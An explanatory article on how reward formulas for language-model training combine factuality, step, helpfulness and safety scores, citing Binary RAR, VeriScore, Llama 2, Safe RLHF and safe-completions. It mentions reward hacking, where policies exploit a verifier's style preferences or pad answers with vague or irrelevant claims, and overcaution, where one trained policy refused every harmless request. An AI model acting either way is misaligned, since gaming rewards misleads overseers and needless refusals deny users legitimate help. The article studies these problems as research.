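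The verifier doesn't count omissions as errors, so an answer of "I don't know" earns full marks. It also passes any claim that the eight passages neither confirm nor contradict, so an answer with 19 true claims and one false one scores 0 only if the passages contradict the false claim.

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3 reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, sampling eight responses per prompt. They compared Binary RAR as a reward with an LLM judge's rating of overall quality and with VeriScore, which extracts the claims from a response, looks for evidence on each and returns the share it finds supported. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. For DPO, they paired responses of similar length and treated the one with the higher VeriScore as better.

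The table gives results for the larger model. The long answers come from two benchmarks, and so do the short ones, for which the model could answer "I don't know."

| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| GRPO, LLM judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
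| GRPO, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| GRPO, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Binary RAR reduced errors most, with little loss of general quality. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares answers to open-ended requests, its score fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% for VeriScore. But its lead over VeriScore on long answers was small and came almost entirely from one benchmark. In biographies, 45.8% of its claims were false, compared with 51.7% for VeriScore, while on the other benchmark the rates were 29.2% and 29.5%.

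With the smaller model, Binary RAR had a clearer advantage on long answers, where 37.7% of its claims were false, compared with 46.9% for VeriScore. VeriScore lowered the AlpacaEval score by about 8%, a smaller drop than with the larger model, while Binary RAR raised it slightly.

Training on the LLM judge's ratings made long answers less accurate. In an example from Chen, Asai and colleagues, correcting the one factual error in a response raised the judge's rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

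Binary RAR mostly removed false claims and kept true ones. The average biography went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The trained model still made about five false claims per biography, so a perfect all-or-nothing checker would have given most of these biographies zero. These false claims may remain partly because the verifier is lenient, since a false claim about an obscure person often has no passage to contradict it.

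On short questions, the model learned to abstain. It declined to answer 55% of the questions in PopQA, a test of facts about well-known and lesser-known subjects, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%. It also abstained on some questions it would have answered correctly, so correct answers fell from about 20% of all questions to 18%. When the researchers told the model to guess anyway, it did as well as before training, so it hadn't forgotten the facts.

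### Why the coarser reward may have won

One possible reason an all-or-nothing reward succeeds, despite discarding information, is that it also discards noise. VeriScore counts a claim as wrong if the search finds no support for it, whereas Binary RAR requires a contradiction. Suppose the search finds no evidence for 5 of the 19 true claims in the earlier example. VeriScore then gives the answer 14/20, or 0.70. Deleting the false claim raises the score only to 14/19, or 0.74, so the failed searches lower the score far more than the error does. A policy trained on VeriScore can therefore gain more by making claims that are easy to look up than by being right about difficult ones.

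GRPO can magnify such noise. If seven responses in a group of eight score 0.95 and the other scores 0.96, the top response gets the same adjusted reward as if it alone had passed a veto. When a binary reward gives all eight responses the same score, the model learns nothing from the group, as with strict rubric vetoes. But here that also prevents training on differences that may be accidental.

The KL penalty works well with a binary reward too. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the probability of every passing response by the same factor, so the trained model keeps the original model's preferences among them. If the original model preferred a clear, detailed answer to a vague one and both pass, the trained model does too. Claim precision also gives all flawless answers the same score, but few long answers are flawless, so much of its effect comes from ranking flawed ones. A policy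 can easily move up that ranking by making vague statements. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the policy trained on VeriScore wrote more superficial, general descriptions.

None of this proves that the veto itself was responsible, because the two rewards also differed in what counts as an error, how much text the verifier read and whether it checked claims separately. The VeriScore run lasted 1,000 steps, half as long as a typical run, because the researchers stopped it early to protect other abilities. Three further rewards help to separate these differences:

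- Turning VeriScore into a pass or fail at 0.5 still harmed general quality. This reward is binary but not a veto, since an answer with 11 true claims and 9 false ones passes.
- Scoring the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict led the policy to write correct but less relevant statements. This is the closest match to averaging against a veto, although it still checks claims one at a time.
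- Asking Binary RAR's own verifier for a rating from 0 to 10 let the policy exploit the verifier's taste in style. The instructions defined the rating mainly as confidence that the response had no error, so it wasn't an average over claims.

These results favour judging the whole response by a strict standard. They don't include the most direct test, which would use the same claim-by-claim verdicts for both rewards and change only whether the reward averages the verdicts or requires every claim to pass.

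### A continuous reward that also checks relevance

The VeriScore reward in that comparison seems to have included only claim precision. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that precision alone invites trouble and used a fuller formula:

R = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × J

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number. J is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 otherwise. The first term is roughly claim precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. Badly formatted responses get −1.

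This reward is compensatory. With λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1, an answer with 19 supported claims and no unsupported ones scores 0.95 for precision, and adding one unsupported claim lowers that to 0.905. Winning the judge's comparison adds 0.1, which is enough to offset two unsupported claims but not three.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first on examples of careful factual reasoning and then with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

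| Reward | Claim precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail, λ = 0.01 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

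When trained for precision alone, this model made more supported claims than before rather than falling silent, but its win rate fell because some of the claims had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney and then recited facts about immigration law. The +1 in the precision term may have discouraged very short answers, since one true claim scores only 0.5 and 19 score 0.95.

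Rewarding detail made the irrelevance worse, while rewarding relevance largely fixed it but lowered precision by 1.6 points. The paper's main model rewards precision and relevance but not detail. A continuous reward can therefore improve accuracy without damaging general quality, so VeriScore's large loss on AlpacaEval may come more from the missing relevance term than from averaging. However, Binary RAR preserved quality without a relevance term. Automatic judges and fact-checkers made all of these measurements, with no human check.

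### A rerun with five models

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained five models with both rewards as baselines for their own method. Their version of the continuous reward included the terms for detail and relevance. They measured performance with an F1 score that combines claim precision with coverage, which is the number of supported claims divided by the number expected for the topic, capped at 1.

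| Model | Original | Continuous reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 | 59.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Binary RAR did better than the continuous reward with three models and worse with two, and the gap was never more than 0.7 points. With Qwen3-8B, Binary RAR had higher precision (62.7% against 60.3%) but lower coverage (76.2% against 78.0%), and these differences nearly cancelled out.

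This near tie is weak evidence because neither reward changed precision much. In the original study, Binary RAR cut the share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies from 76% to 46%. In the rerun, the same model's share of false claims on the biography benchmark was 69% before training and 70% after. The two studies used different fact-checkers, and the training runs may have differed in prompts, length or KL penalty. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the large advantage that Chen, Asai and colleagues report for the veto is supported only by their own experiments.

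### When a factuality reward teaches silence

Suppose each claim a model could make has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others. The expected claim precision, or share of claims that are true, is 0.95 at any length, but the chance that every claim is true is 95% with one claim, 77% with five and 36% with twenty. An all-or-nothing reward therefore favours short answers even when all claims are equally likely to be true. Rewarding claim precision favours dropping only the claims that are less likely than average to be true, but repeating that step eventually leaves only the claim most likely to be true.

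Binary RAR relies on the KL penalty to prevent this. When Chen, Asai and colleagues varied the penalty, a weight of 0.001 let the policy earn its reward with very short, uninformative answers, while a weight of 0.003 kept the answers informative. Their main Qwen3-8B run used 0.001 without much loss of quality, so the weight needed seems to depend on the model.

Averaging can also train a model to say less, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-14B with a reward that averages the estimated probability that each claim in an answer is true. On LongWiki, a benchmark of detailed questions based on Wikipedia, precision rose from 0.44 to 0.72, but recall, their measure of how much the answers covered, fell from 0.66 to 0.37. On two other benchmarks, a judge preferred the trained model's answers in only 37% and 15% of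 comparisons.

To fix this, they rewarded coverage directly. Before training, they sampled eight answers per question from the original model, checked the claims against Wikipedia and made a checklist of the supported ones. A policy trained on a mixture of truthfulness and checklist scores reached 0.55 precision and 0.68 recall on LongWiki, both higher than before training. With the checklist scores alone, recall rose slightly and precision fell.

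A veto could reward coverage too, by paying for each claim in a flawless answer and nothing for a flawed one. If each claim is true with probability p, an answer with n claims then has an expected reward of

n × pⁿ

This is highest at 19 or 20 claims when p is 0.95, and at 4 or 5 when p is 0.8. The policy would make many claims about familiar subjects and few about unfamiliar ones, without a separate penalty for short answers. None of these experiments used such a reward.

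The length of an answer is only part of the problem, because a useful answer should leave out the doubtful claims and keep the rest. Luo and colleagues derive a rule for this. If a true claim is worth u₁ and a false one costs u₂, a model should include a claim when its probability of being true is at least

u₂ / (u₁ + u₂)

If the penalty for a false claim equals the reward for a true one, the threshold for including a claim is a 50% probability that it is true. If a false claim does 19 times as much harm as a true one does good, the threshold is 95%, and if a wrong dose does 999 times as much harm, it is 99.9%. The total score is still a sum, so an answer's strengths can offset a fault. But the best policy under that sum omits a dose whose probability of being correct is below the threshold, however good the rest of the answer is, because including it would lower the expected total. The harm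 ratings in VETSCORE could be used to set the penalties, whereas claim precision and Binary RAR penalize a wrong dose and a wrong publication date equally.

Luo and colleagues' method applies a simpler version, with one threshold for all claims. They labelled each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, had GPT-5 rewrite the final answer using only the reliable steps, and fine-tuned the model on the results. Qwen3-8B's F1 score rose from 65.6 to 69.1, a larger gain than with either reward. Precision rose by 11 points, while coverage fell by 6. Training the same model to abstain from whole answers cut its F1 score to 30.2, because abstaining from a long answer over one doubtful detail also discards the correct information it would have contained.

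### Combining the scores of reasoning steps

The same question applies to steps, instead of claims, in mathematical reasoning. A process reward model scores each step, and common ways to combine the scores are to take their product, minimum or mean, or to use only the last step's score.

Consider a five-step solution with scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.20, 0.95 and 0.95, and another with 0.75 on every step.

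| Rule | One bad step | All steps 0.75 | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.75 | One bad step |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.75 | One bad step |
| Product | 0.16 | 0.24 | All steps 0.75 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.75 | All steps 0.75 |

If the 0.20 means that the third step is probably wrong, the product and the minimum give the sensible order. But many process reward models learn scores that mean something else. In *Monte Carlo estimation*, an inexpensive way to label training data, a language model starts from a given step and finishes the solution several times. The step's label is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. In a common variant, the step is labeled correct if any attempt succeeds. Either way, the score is closer to an estimate of whether the model can reach the right answer from that step than to a judgment of whether the step is correct.

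In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team argue that the right combining rule depends on this difference. Suppose a flawless solution to a hard problem has forecasts of 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.99. The low first score means the problem looked hard at the start, not that the first step was wrong. The minimum would score the solution 0.3, and the product would score it 0.11 because it counts the same early doubt several times. The last score, 0.99, already takes the whole solution into account. The product and the minimum make sense when the labels come from people or an LLM judge, who assess whether each step is correct.

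The Qwen team tested this by having each reward model choose among eight solutions and checking the chosen solution's final answer. They report that the last-step rule was significantly better for several models trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product and the minimum were better for models trained on human or LLM judgements. But three open models trained on Monte Carlo labels don't follow that pattern in their averages over seven benchmarks.

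| Reward model | Last step | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 |

The last-step rule was never best, and the largest gap was 1.8 points. Choosing the most common answer among the eight solutions scored 66.2 without a reward model. The argument about what a step score means is sound, but its practical effect seems to vary between models.

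### Why the rules often come out close

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, compared the combining rules more widely. Their reward model, BiPRM, reads a solution both forwards and backwards, so later steps can reveal a mistake in an earlier one. They tested three versions of different sizes on solutions written by three language models. The average accuracy of the chosen solutions across the nine combinations was 47.5% with the mean, 47.3% with the minimum and 47.0% with the product. The mean beat the minimum in six of the nine. They still used the minimum by default, because one error invalidates a proof.

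Even the maximum, which scores a solution by its best step and ignores every error, reached 45.9%, nearly as high as the minimum. The test therefore shows little about how a rule scores solutions with a serious fault.

One reason averaging didn't hide the bad step is that the solutions were short. They averaged only about three steps, so one bad step made up about a third of the mean, whereas one false claim in an answer with 20 claims makes up a twentieth.

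The minimum and last-step rules also give the same score when the last step has the lowest score. The Qwen team found that this happened in more than 40% of solutions for four of the open reward models they examined. These models were mostly scoring the final answer, regardless of how the formula was meant to use the earlier steps.

The test also doesn't penalize faulty reasoning that ends in the right answer. The Qwen team trained the same base model on different kinds of labels. The version trained on human labels was the best at locating errors, with an F1 score of 56.5, compared with 40.1 for a version trained on the team's own Monte Carlo labels. But it was slightly worse at choosing solutions with correct final answers (64.9 against 65.9). A strict reward model can lose points on this test by rejecting a solution that reached the right answer through a wrong step.

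The minimum step score also can't reflect an error that the step scores miss. On solutions with right answers but wrong steps, the Qwen team's two reward models found the error in 54% and 58% of cases, while the best of the other models found it in 38% on average.

### Proofs and advice

The weakest-link argument applies to proofs because later steps rely on earlier ones. One problem in the BiPRM study asks for the radius of a circle whose area divided by its circumference is 20. The solution correctly writes πr² / (2πr) = 20 but then drops the 2 and concludes that r = 20, when the answer is 40. BiPRM scored the five steps 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 0.18 and 0.00. The three good steps raise the mean to 0.64 even though the conclusion is still wrong, while the minimum and the product are both 0.

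Even in mathematics, the argument applies to the finished proof, not to all the work behind it. A reasoning model may try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Scoring the whole record by its worst step would penalise the model for a mistake it had already corrected.

In most advice, the claims depend less on one another. If a reply about a child's fever gives the wrong year for the invention of the thermometer, its advice about fluids is still right. Scoring the reply by its lowest-scoring claim would treat that error like a recommendation to give a tenfold overdose. The reason to veto a reply that recommends the overdose is the harm it could do, not a logical link between the dose and the other claims.

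However, some parts of an answer do depend on each other. To work out a dose, the reply might take the child's weight, multiply it by the recommended amount per kilogram and convert the result into millilitres of syrup. A mistake in any step makes the final figure wrong, so the minimum or the product of the step scores suits that calculation. A dangerous dose could then fail the whole reply regardless of its other scores, while the scores for unrelated advice about fluids and rest are averaged as usual.

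## Reward formulas that AI developers have published

Several developers have published formulas that combine a helpfulness score with a safety score. These formulas range from a weighted sum to something close to a veto. Most of the tests involve requests for harmful content, such as help with a crime, and provide little evidence about honest mistakes, such as a wrong dose.

### Llama 2

Meta trained two preference reward models for the chat version of Llama 2, one on comparisons of helpfulness and one on comparisons of safety. The two goals can conflict, and Meta's researchers thought that this might confuse a single model. *Llama 2* (2023) gives the rule for combining the two scores, which both run from 0 to 1:

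R = safety score, if the prompt has a safety tag or the safety score is below 0.15

R = helpfulness score, otherwise

Meta gave a safety tag to each prompt that might elicit an unsafe response. It then converted the reward score, R, to log-odds, rescaled it and subtracted the usual KL penalty, which grows as the model being trained diverges from the original model.

On untagged prompts, the formula comes close to vetoing unsafe answers. An answer with a helpfulness score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.9 if its safety score is 0.16, but only 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14. In log-odds, that is a fall from 2.2 to −1.8. Below the threshold, extra helpfulness adds nothing. However, the unsafe answer at 0.14 still scores higher than a safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.10. On tagged prompts, helpfulness doesn't count, so a curt refusal can score as high as a careful and useful answer.

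The threshold is the formula's weak point. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but 45% of the unsafe responses scored above it. On an untagged prompt, such a response keeps its full helpfulness score. Using a fixed threshold also means treating a score learned from comparisons as an absolute measure, although Bradley–Terry training leaves the zero point arbitrary. Meta found, however, that its reward models' scores matched annotators' ratings on a seven-point scale well overall.

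### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (2023) describes a method that trains a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. Annotators' safe-or-unsafe labels give the cost model a meaningful zero, so a positive cost means that a response is harmful. The researchers began with a veto on every response:

maximise expected helpfulness, subject to cost ≤ 0 for every response

Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for everything a policy might write, so they replaced it with a limit on the average:

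maximise expected helpfulness, subject to expected cost + d ≤ 0

where d sets a margin of safety. Under this limit, harmless responses can make up for harmful ones. Nine responses with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of +10 average −0.8, which satisfies the limit if d is 0.5.

To enforce the limit, training in effect maximises

helpfulness − λ × cost

and raises λ when the average cost is too high and lowers it when the policy is safe enough. Within a single response this is a weighted sum, so it is compensatory, but the weight on harm changes during training.

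The researchers compared the adjustable weight with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. Fixed weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjustable weight.

"Safe RLHF" also reports an experiment in which annotators weighed helpfulness and safety themselves and gave one overall preference, instead of a separate preference for each. A policy trained on the overall preferences became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. Annotators also agreed with each other less often about overall preferences (62%) than about helpfulness (69%) or safety (67%).

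Over three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of harmful responses from Alpaca-7B, a small research model, fell from 53.1% to 2.5% on the evaluation prompts. The last two rounds added prompts from deliberate attacks on the model, and every round added new annotations, so the improvement didn't come from the formula alone.

Later methods keep the two models but change the limit or how training applies it. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to models that take images as well as text. They found training highly unstable at first and added a bound to steady it. Their annotators also graded harm as minor, moderate or severe. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists other variants, including one that replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence safety guarantee.

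### Rule-based rewards

At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, kept a preference reward model trained only on helpfulness and added points for following written rules:

R = preference score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Most φ terms are a judge model's probability that a statement about the response is true, for example that the response contains a short apology, criticises the user or complies with the request. Others give the probability that the response belongs to a class such as "ideal" or "unacceptable", which the researchers calculate by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant statements. The sum therefore includes some conjunctive scoring.

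One published example of instructions for human annotators covers requests that a model should refuse. A perfect refusal gets a 7, and annotators subtract one point for each flaw, such as a judgmental tone. A response with any disallowed content gets a 1, however good the rest is.

To make the sum reproduce a ranking like this, the researchers fitted the weights to examples. Each prompt that called for a refusal had an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with the disallowed content. The loss for each pair was

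max(0, 1 + R(worse response) − R(better response))

which is zero once the better response leads by at least 1 point.

Suppose the preference model gives a harmful answer 4 and an ideal refusal 2. The rules then have to favour the refusal by 3 points, which puts it 1 point ahead. With that advantage, the refusal also beats any similar answer with a preference score below 5, but it loses to a more polished harmful answer that scores 6. The formula is therefore compensatory, because a high enough preference score can outweigh the penalty, although the penalties are fitted to work like a veto on the examples used for fitting. The penalty also depends on the judge's confidence. If a harmful passage is easy to overlook and the judge gives only a 30% probability that the answer complies with the request, only 30% of the penalty for complying applies.

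Mu and colleagues' reviewers compared three policies:

| Training | Free of disallowed content | No needless refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety ratings added | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules gave the best balance, although human ratings prevented more harm. A veto learned from comparisons can easily spread to answers that nobody meant to forbid. The first policy trained on the human ratings, for example, refused every harmless request in the test set because the comparisons included too few needless refusals ranked low.

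Applying the rules requires a capable model as the judge. The largest model that Mu and colleagues tried judged 93.6% of the statements correctly on average, and the smallest judged about 43.8% correctly.

### Safe-completions: helpfulness times safety

OpenAI's earlier safety training taught models to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows that this was brittle by comparing two requests for the same electrical specifications for igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered the technically worded request in full and refused the blunter one. *Safe-completions*, the method OpenAI used for GPT-5, evaluates the answer instead. GPT-5 withheld the specifications even when the request was technically worded, but offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers.

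For each safety-related prompt, one reward model scores safety and another scores helpfulness. The reward is

r = h × s

The safety score s is 1 if the response follows OpenAI's content policy, 0 if it clearly or severely violates it, and in between for borderline or minor violations. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives.

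The table applies the formula to four invented responses and compares it with a plain mean and with Llama 2's rule for untagged prompts.

| Response | h | s | Product | Mean | Llama 2 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full help, severe violation | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Full help, slight violation | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Safe, half-useful | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Safe, bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

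Multiplying helpfulness by safety rules out a response only when the violation is severe. A fully helpful answer with a severe violation scores 0, but one with a slight violation scores 0.9, compared with 0.6 for a safe, half-useful answer. A fully helpful answer beats a fully safe one whenever its safety score is higher than the safe answer's helpfulness score. Yuan and colleagues say the aim is to "maximize helpfulness while strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints", which is a stricter standard than the formula applies.

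The penalty for a given violation also grows with the quality of the answer. Lowering s from 1 to 0.9 reduces the reward by 0.10 for a fully helpful answer but by only 0.03 for an answer with h = 0.3. Strengths therefore can't accumulate until they outweigh a fixed penalty, as they can when the scores are added. The logarithm of the product is log h + log s, which has the same form as the log-sigmoid sum that Wang, Nagpal and colleagues derived from the requirement that a response be good on every property.

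Indirect helpfulness is important in this design because it lets a good refusal earn a high reward. If only direct help counted, every refusal would score close to 0, and a policy would gain almost nothing by refusing instead of giving instructions for a bomb. A refusal that gives a reason and suggests a safe alternative might score 0.7, so the policy can still learn from requests it can't safely fulfill.

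Even so, the reward never falls below 0, so a catastrophic answer gets the same score as a useless one. Because training maximises the average reward, a policy can still gain by risking an occasional 0.

### Comparisons with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues tested two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses to each. About two-thirds were about illicit activity, and the rest were about erotic content, hate or sensitive information. A classifier labelled each prompt benign, malicious or *dual-use*, meaning the request might be legitimate but a detailed answer could help someone do harm.

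The controlled comparison used two models with the same architecture and the same training, except that one had refusal training and the other had safe-completion training. The two were about equally safe on benign and malicious prompts, but the safe-completion model gave safe answers to dual-use prompts more often. Its safe answers were also slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored more than 1 point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4.

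Part of that last gain comes from how the scale defines helpfulness. A bare refusal scores 1, a refusal that adds safety education scores 2, and one that adds useful alternatives scores 3. Safe-completion training teaches models to add both. The average also leaves out unsafe responses, so it covers a different set of responses for each model.

The safe-completion model's unsafe answers were usually less harmful than the refusal-trained model's. A separate grader, working without the content policy, rated fewer of them as moderate or high in harm and more as low or negligible. On malicious prompts about illicit activity, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe, but Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor. The formula would encourage minor failures, because a response with a minor violation keeps most of its reward in training but counts as fully unsafe in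 the test.

The second pair was o3 and the reasoning version of GPT-5. GPT-5's answers were safe more often than o3's, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, and its safe answers were more helpful. On another 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. On the same 620 prompts, the controlled pair were equally safe, and safe-completion training raised helpfulness by about half a point.

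People who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared answers to 2,000 of the prompts about illicit activity, with three to five reviewers for each pair of answers.

| Models | Safe answers | More helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

The reviewers also gave the lowest safety rating to the controlled safe-completion model a third less often than to its counterpart, and to GPT-5 half as often as to o3. They preferred the safe-completion models when they weighed safety and helpfulness together.

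GPT-5 and o3 also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so comparing them can't show how much of GPT-5's improvement came from safe-completions. The controlled pair is better evidence for the method as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying h and s. Safe-completion training also begins with examples that teach the model to choose between a direct answer, a partial answer and a refusal with alternatives. OpenAI had also revised its policy on illicit activity to allow general information that doesn't meaningfully help someone commit a crime. Yuan and colleagues don't report a version that used the same examples and graders but added h and s instead of multiplying them.

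### When the safety score misses the fault

Multiplying the helpfulness score by the safety score s penalizes a harmful passage only if the passage lowers s. Both reward models score the final response as a whole, so if the safety model fails to detect one harmful sentence in a long answer, s stays at 1 and the answer keeps its full helpfulness score. Safety classifiers often miss harmful passages as the amount of harmless text around them grows.

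The formula can also fail when the safety model detects the harmful sentence but still gives the response 0.8 because everything else is fine. If the response is fully helpful, its final score is 0.8, enough to beat most cautious alternatives. Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores was meant to prevent harm from being averaged away, but the safety score already includes that averaging, and the formula can't undo it.

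Some serious faults may not count as safety violations, because the safety score measures compliance with a policy on content such as illicit activity, hate and private data. If a parent asks about a child's fever and the reply gives a dose ten times too high, the request is innocent and the overdose is a mistake rather than help with wrongdoing. Unless the policy covers such mistakes, the overdose can lower the reward only through the helpfulness score, h. If the helpfulness model scores the reply as nine-tenths of what the parent needed, the reward could be 0.9.

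### What OpenAI has disclosed since

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), all the GPT-5 models use safe-completions. OpenAI also rewarded them for avoiding sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) and for admitting that they couldn't complete impossible tasks. The card's descriptions of these two rewards don't include their weights or how they combine with the helpfulness and safety scores. A response with a severe violation can still earn points for candor if OpenAI adds these rewards to the product of the helpfulness and safety scores, but not if it multiplies them in.

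The GPT-5 system card gives more detail about evaluation than about training. It measures factual errors in two ways: the share of claims that are false, which is an average, and the share of responses with at least one major false claim, which works like a veto because one such claim counts against the whole response. Compared with o3, the reasoning version of GPT-5 had a 65% lower share of false claims and 78% fewer responses with at least one major false claim. The non-reasoning version had reductions of 26% and 44% compared with GPT-4o. OpenAI doesn't present either measure as a training reward.

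In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* described the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same". The "safe completion rate" in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a test result, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions don't break policy. The card's sections on general training and alignment training describe teaching the model to apply OpenAI's published principles to a large and varied set of examples, but give no reward formula. OpenAI says that training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions, but doesn't say by how much.

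OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 2026) still had a "Safe Completions" heading, but the name alone doesn't show whether OpenAI still multiplies the two scores.

The Astra card includes one explicit formula, which adjusts scores on OpenAI's health benchmarks for length. On HealthBench Professional, which tests answers to clinicians, a response loses 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and a shorter response gains points at the same rate. OpenAI says it makes this adjustment because longer answers have more chances to satisfy positive criteria. The adjustment lowered Astra's average score from 68.2 to 64.7. The formula reduces the benefit of padding, but it deducts no more for a dangerous sentence than for a harmless one of the same length.

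### A weighted sum from 2026

Compensatory designs, in which a high score for helpfulness can offset a low score for harmlessness, remain in use. *Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that included researchers at the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a reward model for systems that read both images and text. GPT-4o rated each training response from −2 to 2 for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and weighted the two ratings according to the user's request. The reward model learned to predict the weighted score.

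This reward model correctly ranked 96.3% of pairs whose labelled scores differed by at least 2, compared with 79.1% for a model with a single overall score. But the labels came from the weighted sum, so the result shows only that the model learned the sum well.

Requests that seem to be purely about helpfulness can get a weight of 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, although Wen and colleagues adjust the weights when GPT-4o's repeated ratings are more consistent on one quality than the other. A parent's question about a fever could easily look like such a request. If the response recommended a dangerous dose, even the lowest harmlessness rating would not change its score under those weights.

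## Rewards for spans, sentences and tokens

A single score for a whole response doesn't show which part is at fault. If a reply about a child's fever contains one dangerous dose, training should ideally make that passage less likely without changing the advice about fluids and rest. Some researchers therefore score parts of a response, such as marked stretches of text (*span-level rewards*), sentences, short phrases or single tokens. This addresses *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which parts of a response earned its reward.

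### One score for five sentences

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple update for a policy that receives one reward per response:

(R − b) × gradient of log π(response)

A policy-gradient update multiplies the gradient of the response's log-probability, which is the direction that makes the response more likely, by R − b. Here R is the reward and b is a baseline, such as the average reward for the prompt. The response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so every token gets the same multiplier, much as in GRPO.

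Suppose a five-sentence reply recommends fluids, rest and light clothing, gives a dose ten times too high in its fourth sentence, and ends with the warning signs that call for a doctor. A sentence scorer gives the dose −1 and every other sentence 1, so the reply's mean is 0.6, compared with the policy's usual average of 0.4 per sentence. A veto that scores safe replies 1 and dangerous ones 0 gives this reply 0, compared with the policy's usual average of 0.3 per reply. The table shows the number that multiplies each sentence's share of the update.

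| Sentence | Mean of whole reply | Veto on whole reply | Sentence's own score | Own and later scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fluids | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| 2. Rest | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| 3. Light clothing | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| 4. Dangerous dose | +0.2 | −0.3 | −1.4 | −0.8 |
| 5. Warning signs | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.6 | +0.6 |

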